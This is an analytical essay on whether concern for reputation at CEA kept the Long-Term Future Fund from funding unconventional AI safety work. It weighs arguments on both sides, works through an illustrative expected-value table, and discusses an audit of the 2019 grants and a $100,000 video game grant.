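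In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) wrote that no participant can block another's grant. But funders can send their money through Lightcone's own charity and company, and Habryka kept the right to refuse particular grants paid this way. He also expected occasional legal restrictions. Whoever handles the money therefore still has some power to refuse grants, as CEA did. Unlike at CEA, a refused grant doesn't need a new donor, because the funder can pay the grantee directly.

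The arrangement also carried a reputational risk, because Habryka ran the platform and was one of the LTFF managers deciding where the Fund's money went. Lightcone waived its usual 5% fees, which would have been about $100,000 on the roughly $2 million Habryka expected the Fund to contribute. A commenter on the closing announcement approved of the waiver but said the more important conflict of interest was in choosing grant recipients, many of whom would probably be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them.

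Habryka expected Moskovitz to be among the large funders in Lightcone Commons' first round, two years after the two had argued about Good Ventures. By mid-November 2026, Lightcone Commons had decided that round's grants and published a report on them.

The Transformative AI Fund stayed inside CEA. Its scope still includes the legally complex and reputationally risky grants that had caused friction. Parikh understood that EA Funds and CEA were working on better processes for these grants, but the announcement did not describe them. At the launch, EA Funds said the new fund would have a full-time team under Lowe Lundin, a former head of AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, and would typically make grants of less than $150,000. Full-time staff may have more time to work through difficult cases with CEA's lawyers, but CEA will still host the fund.

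EA Funds promised to publish a first quarterly report before the end of 2026, explaining some representative grants. It will leave sensitive grants out of its public database but count them in the totals. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) explains that the charity, which advises donors on where to give, would not apply its assessment of the LTFF to a fund with a different team and scope. The charity plans to evaluate the new fund in early 2027, once there are grants to examine.

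## Whether concern for reputation kept money from unconventional AI safety work

Parikh's closing announcement shows that CEA's limits affected which grants the managers would consider. It doesn't show that the limits were too strict, because some of the grants they discouraged may have deserved refusal. Anyone who thinks concern about reputation deprived AI safety of good projects has to show that it made grant decisions worse on average.

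### The case that funders were too cautious

Nobody seems to have set out this argument in full, but its parts appear in remarks by Habryka, Moskovitz and various commenters. Put together, it runs:

1. Unusual projects look worse to outsiders than ordinary ones do.
2. How bad a project looks is a poor guide to how bad it is.
3. People blame decision-makers for embarrassing grants, but not for good projects they turned down.
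4. So decision-makers refuse good unusual projects too often.

Habryka and the people who mocked his grants both accepted the first premise, but it applies to some projects more than others. In April 2019 another manager, Alex Zhu, recommended $30,000 each for three people trying to clarify the basic concepts of AI safety. According to the Long-Term Future Fund, Nikhil Kunapuli was studying how ecosystems survive mutations, to understand how an AI system might explore safely. Anand Srinivasan wanted to prove what particular AI systems can and cannot represent internally. David Girardo was using category theory and theoretical neuroscience to describe hierarchies of abstraction. This research was unconventional, but it probably wouldn't have attracted much press coverage.

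Grants for conventional projects can look bad too. One commenter objected to Lauren Lee's grant partly because organisations had a history of giving what were "essentially sinecures" to members of the Bay Area community. This complaint about favouritism would apply equally to a conventional project run by an insider. If worry about reputation distorted the Fund's choices, it probably affected videos, games, community projects and work on digital minds more than technical research.

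Habryka was the main defender of the second premise. In his write-up on CFAR, he pointed out that many early arguments for taking AI risk seriously were "weird" because they relied on philosophical reasoning and were hard to test by experiment. He also praised the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early alignment organisation, for working on the problem before it brought anyone funding or status. A funder that screened out strange ideas then would have missed the whole field. But AI safety is one strange idea that succeeded, and most people have forgotten the ones that didn't, so the example shows that a weird project can be excellent without showing that weird projects are as good as others on average.

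A manager who accepts the second premise should stop treating strangeness as evidence of bad research, but still has to weigh the harm to EA's reputation. If a grant convinces people that EA is a cult, this harms EA even if they are wrong.

The third premise is plausible because critics can point to a bad grant and its cost, but not to a project that never started. Moskovitz thought critics would hold him responsible for his grantees even if the money went through an intermediary, and commenters in 2019 feared that harsh criticism would drive grantmakers away. But funders are also blamed for refusals. Habryka and others criticised Good Ventures at length for the areas it dropped, and several rejected applicants asked the LTFF to explain itself in public.

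The Fund stood to gain from making bold grants, since it told donors that it backed projects others found too risky. CEA, its host, would have earned little praise for supporting an obscure researcher. The third premise therefore describes CEA better than it describes the Fund's managers.

Even if all three premises are true, they don't establish the "too often" in the conclusion. If the managers were too fond of unusual projects to begin with, some extra caution would have corrected that mistake.

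### The case that funders were too careless

The opposing argument is that much of the harm from a scandal falls on people who had no say in the grant, such as a student who runs a local EA group or a safety researcher hoping for a meeting with a government department. The fund's managers might never hear about the damage. A funder that ignores this harm will approve too many risky grants, even if it sincerely wants to do good.

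Moskovitz made a version of this argument when he said that some grants harmed the movement's brand as well as his own interests. Habryka used the same reasoning in his original complaint about press coverage of the EA Hotel.

Zhang had written a separate post about adverse selection, the risk that a funder who considers projects others have rejected will fund ones they rejected for good reason. The risk grows with the number of funders, because a project needs only one of them to accept it. Most of the post's examples came from Zhang's work at the LTFF, and other grantmakers or private donors later funded many of them. So a refusal by the Fund often didn't stop a project, though later funding doesn't show how those projects turned out.

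The argument is weaker because a grant's benefits also reach people who had no say in it. If a grant makes AI safer, the student and the researcher gain along with everybody else. Funders will approve too many grants only if they count the shared benefits more fully than the shared harms. That seems likely for an enthusiastic grantmaker, but nobody has shown it for the LTFF. Its managers and donors mostly belonged to the movement, so a scandal would have hurt them too.

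Claims of reputational harm are also easy to make and hard to check. Anyone who dislikes a project can predict that it will embarrass the movement, as kbog did about the Harry Potter books without giving an example. If such predictions were enough to stop a grant, the most easily embarrassed people could block any project that embarrassed them.

### How both mistakes can happen

An example with invented numbers shows that the two arguments are compatible. Suppose a grant has a 20% chance of producing 10 units of benefit and a 2% chance of causing 50 units of reputational harm. The expected benefit is 2 units and the expected harm is 1 unit, so the grant is worth making.

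Now suppose the host counts all the harm, because the scandal would hit its own programmes, but only 40% of the benefit, because most of that goes to people outside them. It weighs 0.8 units of benefit against 1 unit of harm and refuses the grant. A separate funder counts the whole benefit but only the tenth of the harm that it bears. It rightly approves this grant, but it would also approve if the chance of scandal were 5%, when the grant would do more harm than good.

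| Chance of scandal | True net value | Value to the host | Value to the separate funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 − 1 = +1 | 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 | 2 − 0.1 = +1.9 |
| 5% | 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 | 0.8 − 2.5 = −1.7 | 2 − 0.25 = +1.75 |

The grant is worth making as long as the chance of scandal is below 4%. The host refuses anything above 1.6%, so it turns down good grants when the chance is between 1.6% and 4%. The separate funder approves grants up to 40%, so it makes bad ones once the chance passes 4%.

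Whether too much or too little caution is the more common mistake depends on how many parties must agree to a grant. An LTFF grant needed both a willing manager and a willing host, so the more cautious of the two could block it. When any one of several funders can pay for a project, it goes ahead if the least cautious is willing. The same project could therefore meet too much caution at the LTFF and too little elsewhere.

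Managers rarely worked through numbers like these. In a comment under the Long-Term Future Fund's April 2023 recommendations, someone writing for the fund guessed that managers made explicit rough calculations for 5–20% of grants. More calculation might not have helped much. The grant in the example is worth making at a 2% chance of scandal but not at 5%, and nobody can reliably tell those chances apart by reading an application.

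### An audit of the 2019 grants

The best figures on how adventurous the Fund was come from the reader who listed the disputed April 2019 recommendations. This commenter wanted to know how much of the money went to recipients that individual donors and large funders like Open Philanthropy would have missed. The answer was everything except the grants to three established organisations: $150,000 for CFAR, $50,000 for MIRI and $50,000 for Ought, a nonprofit that applied alignment ideas to practical tools. That left 20 of the 23 recommendations, worth $673,150, or about 73% of the $923,150 total. (One line of the comment gives $723,150, which is a slip.)

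The commenter then made a more conservative estimate by leaving out the $138,000 of disputed recommendations, about 15% of the total. The remaining 16 recommendations were worth $535,150, or 58% of the total.

A fund that was very afraid of embarrassment would not have published a list like this one. But the 73% measures how new or small the recipients were rather than how strange they looked. That share includes a postdoctoral position at Harvard, a one-day biosecurity meeting and Metaculus, a forecasting site with about 10,000 registered users. Several of the projects had little to do with AI. The commenter also inferred from the type of recipient that larger funders would have missed them, without checking each case.

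The 15% is also a poor measure of reputational risk, because the objections were mainly about weak evidence. The commenter considered the four grants unconventional but thought donors to such a fund should expect grants like these.

### The $100,000 video game

Complaints about a grant's results are easy to confuse with complaints about its appearance. For example, *Review of Past Grants*, a 2024 post on the EA Forum, criticised a $100,000 grant that the Fund had made in July 2022 to Lone Pine Games. The grant was to develop and market a video game about the "stop button problem", the difficulty of designing an AI system that will let people switch it off. Almost two years later, the critic could find no trace of the game. The company's only release was a city-building game from 2020, which it had since abandoned.

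Most of the criticism was about results. Robert Miles had already explained the problem in two videos in 2017, and the critic doubted that even a decent game would affect the long-term future. The same money could have saved 20 to 30 children's lives or paid for about 4,000 cataract operations. These objections would apply equally to a sober documentary that was never released. The critic came closer to complaining about appearance when saying that some of the Fund's grants looked like support for passion projects, better suited to Kickstarter than to effective giving.

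One commenter was wary of treating proposals as obvious failures just because they "sound weird". The commenter argued that a game might reach people who don't watch videos about AI, and that a critic who thinks public awareness is useless should argue against all attempts to raise it.

The manager who had evaluated the grant agreed that it was bad in retrospect and probably wouldn't make it again. In mid-2022 EA had plenty of money, partly from the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed that November, and good projects were hard to find. The manager added that most early software ventures fail, and that $100,000 buys only two to five months of a competent engineer's time at market rates.

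The evaluator and someone else at the Fund disagreed about whether educational games work, not about how paying for one would look. The other person was sceptical of such games in general and knew of no lasting effect from *Universal Paperclips*, a popular game about an AI that turns everything into paperclips, even though it had attracted more than 450,000 players in 11 days. The evaluator knew several people who had discovered AI safety ideas through the game and thought it would have been worth more than $100,000.

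A project that was easy to ridicule still got money, so appearance did not always prevent funding, at least when funding was plentiful. But the post is also the kind of criticism we would expect if the third premise is true. The critic could name the company and the sum, and nobody could have written the same post about a game the Fund had turned down. Poor results can also damage a funder's reputation, even if the project sounded sensible, because donors may stop trusting the funder's judgement.

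One failure cannot show whether the Fund took too many risks. A funder that makes grants with a low chance of success expects most of them to fail, and has to judge them by whether the few successes justify the total spent. Commenters could point to only one published evaluation of the Fund's past grants, which covered about two dozen. Without a comparison of how unusual and ordinary grants performed, neither side can show that the Fund should have made more of one kind.

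### The projects nobody saw

Even a perfect evaluation of past grants would leave out the projects that the Fund refused. Suppose 80 unusual projects and 10 ordinary ones deserve money, and a fund supports 20 of the unusual ones and all 10 of the ordinary ones. The fund would look bold because two thirds of its grants went to unusual projects, even though it refused three quarters of the unusual projects that deserved support.

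In the year to March 2023, the Fund supported 263 of its 878 applications, or 30%, according to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*. The share had risen from 16% in 2020, but this is weak evidence that the Fund had become bolder, because its applicants and budget had also changed.

Outsiders know little about the applications that failed. The Fund rarely gave rejected applicants feedback, and one manager worried that criticising them publicly could seem like "punching down". The Fund's *The grant decision boundary* described projects that the Fund had narrowly accepted or rejected, including a six-month stipend for independent AI safety research, but fictionalised them to protect the applicants. Readers could see roughly how good a marginal project was, but couldn't find out what happened to a real one. There is also no record of people who never applied because they expected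 to be rejected.

There is no documented case of the Fund or its host refusing a named AI safety project on reputational grounds. The nearest evidence comes from 2019, when a few applicants let Habryka post his feedback. He thought ALLFED, a group preparing for catastrophes that disrupt food or electricity supplies, worked on a less important problem than the projects he usually recommended. He also had doubts about its partly remote team and its base in Alaska. Jeffrey Ladish wanted to study how civilisation could recover from a collapse, but Habryka had not heard of a likely collapse that people could usefully prepare for. Another applicant, who had asked for $12,375 to build a database of researchers on AI safety and other existential risks, also wanted an explanation, but Habryka kept postponing his reply.

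Neither of the two explanations mentions bad publicity. But they are a poor sample, because applicants with embarrassing projects would be less likely to want them discussed publicly, and managers might be reluctant to tell applicants that their work would make EA look bad.

Unusual projects could also be rejected for reasons other than reputation. Habryka often rejected promising plans because he had no time to assess the applicant. He estimated that checking a stranger properly took at least 5 extra hours, and often 10, and that without such checks the average grant would do more harm than good. He had never dealt directly with about 6 of the 14 grantees he wrote up that spring. Referrals and public discussions helped him judge people he didn't know, but an outsider with an unusual idea might have neither.

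The Long-Term Future Fund's closing announcement gave another reason. Parikh thought grantmakers rarely knew any one area deeply enough to become confident in promising but "low status" ideas. The managers also disagreed about the research, and some thought projects their colleagues found exciting were useless. Any of these could have kept money from unconventional work even if no one worried about reputation.

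Concern about appearances could also make a grant smaller without stopping it. In the 2023 question session, a manager said that stipends for graduate students were difficult to set. The Fund's normal policy was to pay 70% of what a person could earn elsewhere, which for a technically skilled student might be far more than universities pay. One consideration against paying that much was that it would "look weird" and draw attention. A student who got less for this reason would still appear in the records as a successful applicant.

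Parikh's account of adapting to CEA is therefore still the best evidence that caution did harm. It makes it likely that some good projects were lost, but doesn't show how many of them concerned AI safety. The Fund's private records might help. If they show which applications the managers rejected because of reputation, someone could trace the projects that were funded elsewhere and check whether they did useful work, caused a scandal, or did neither.
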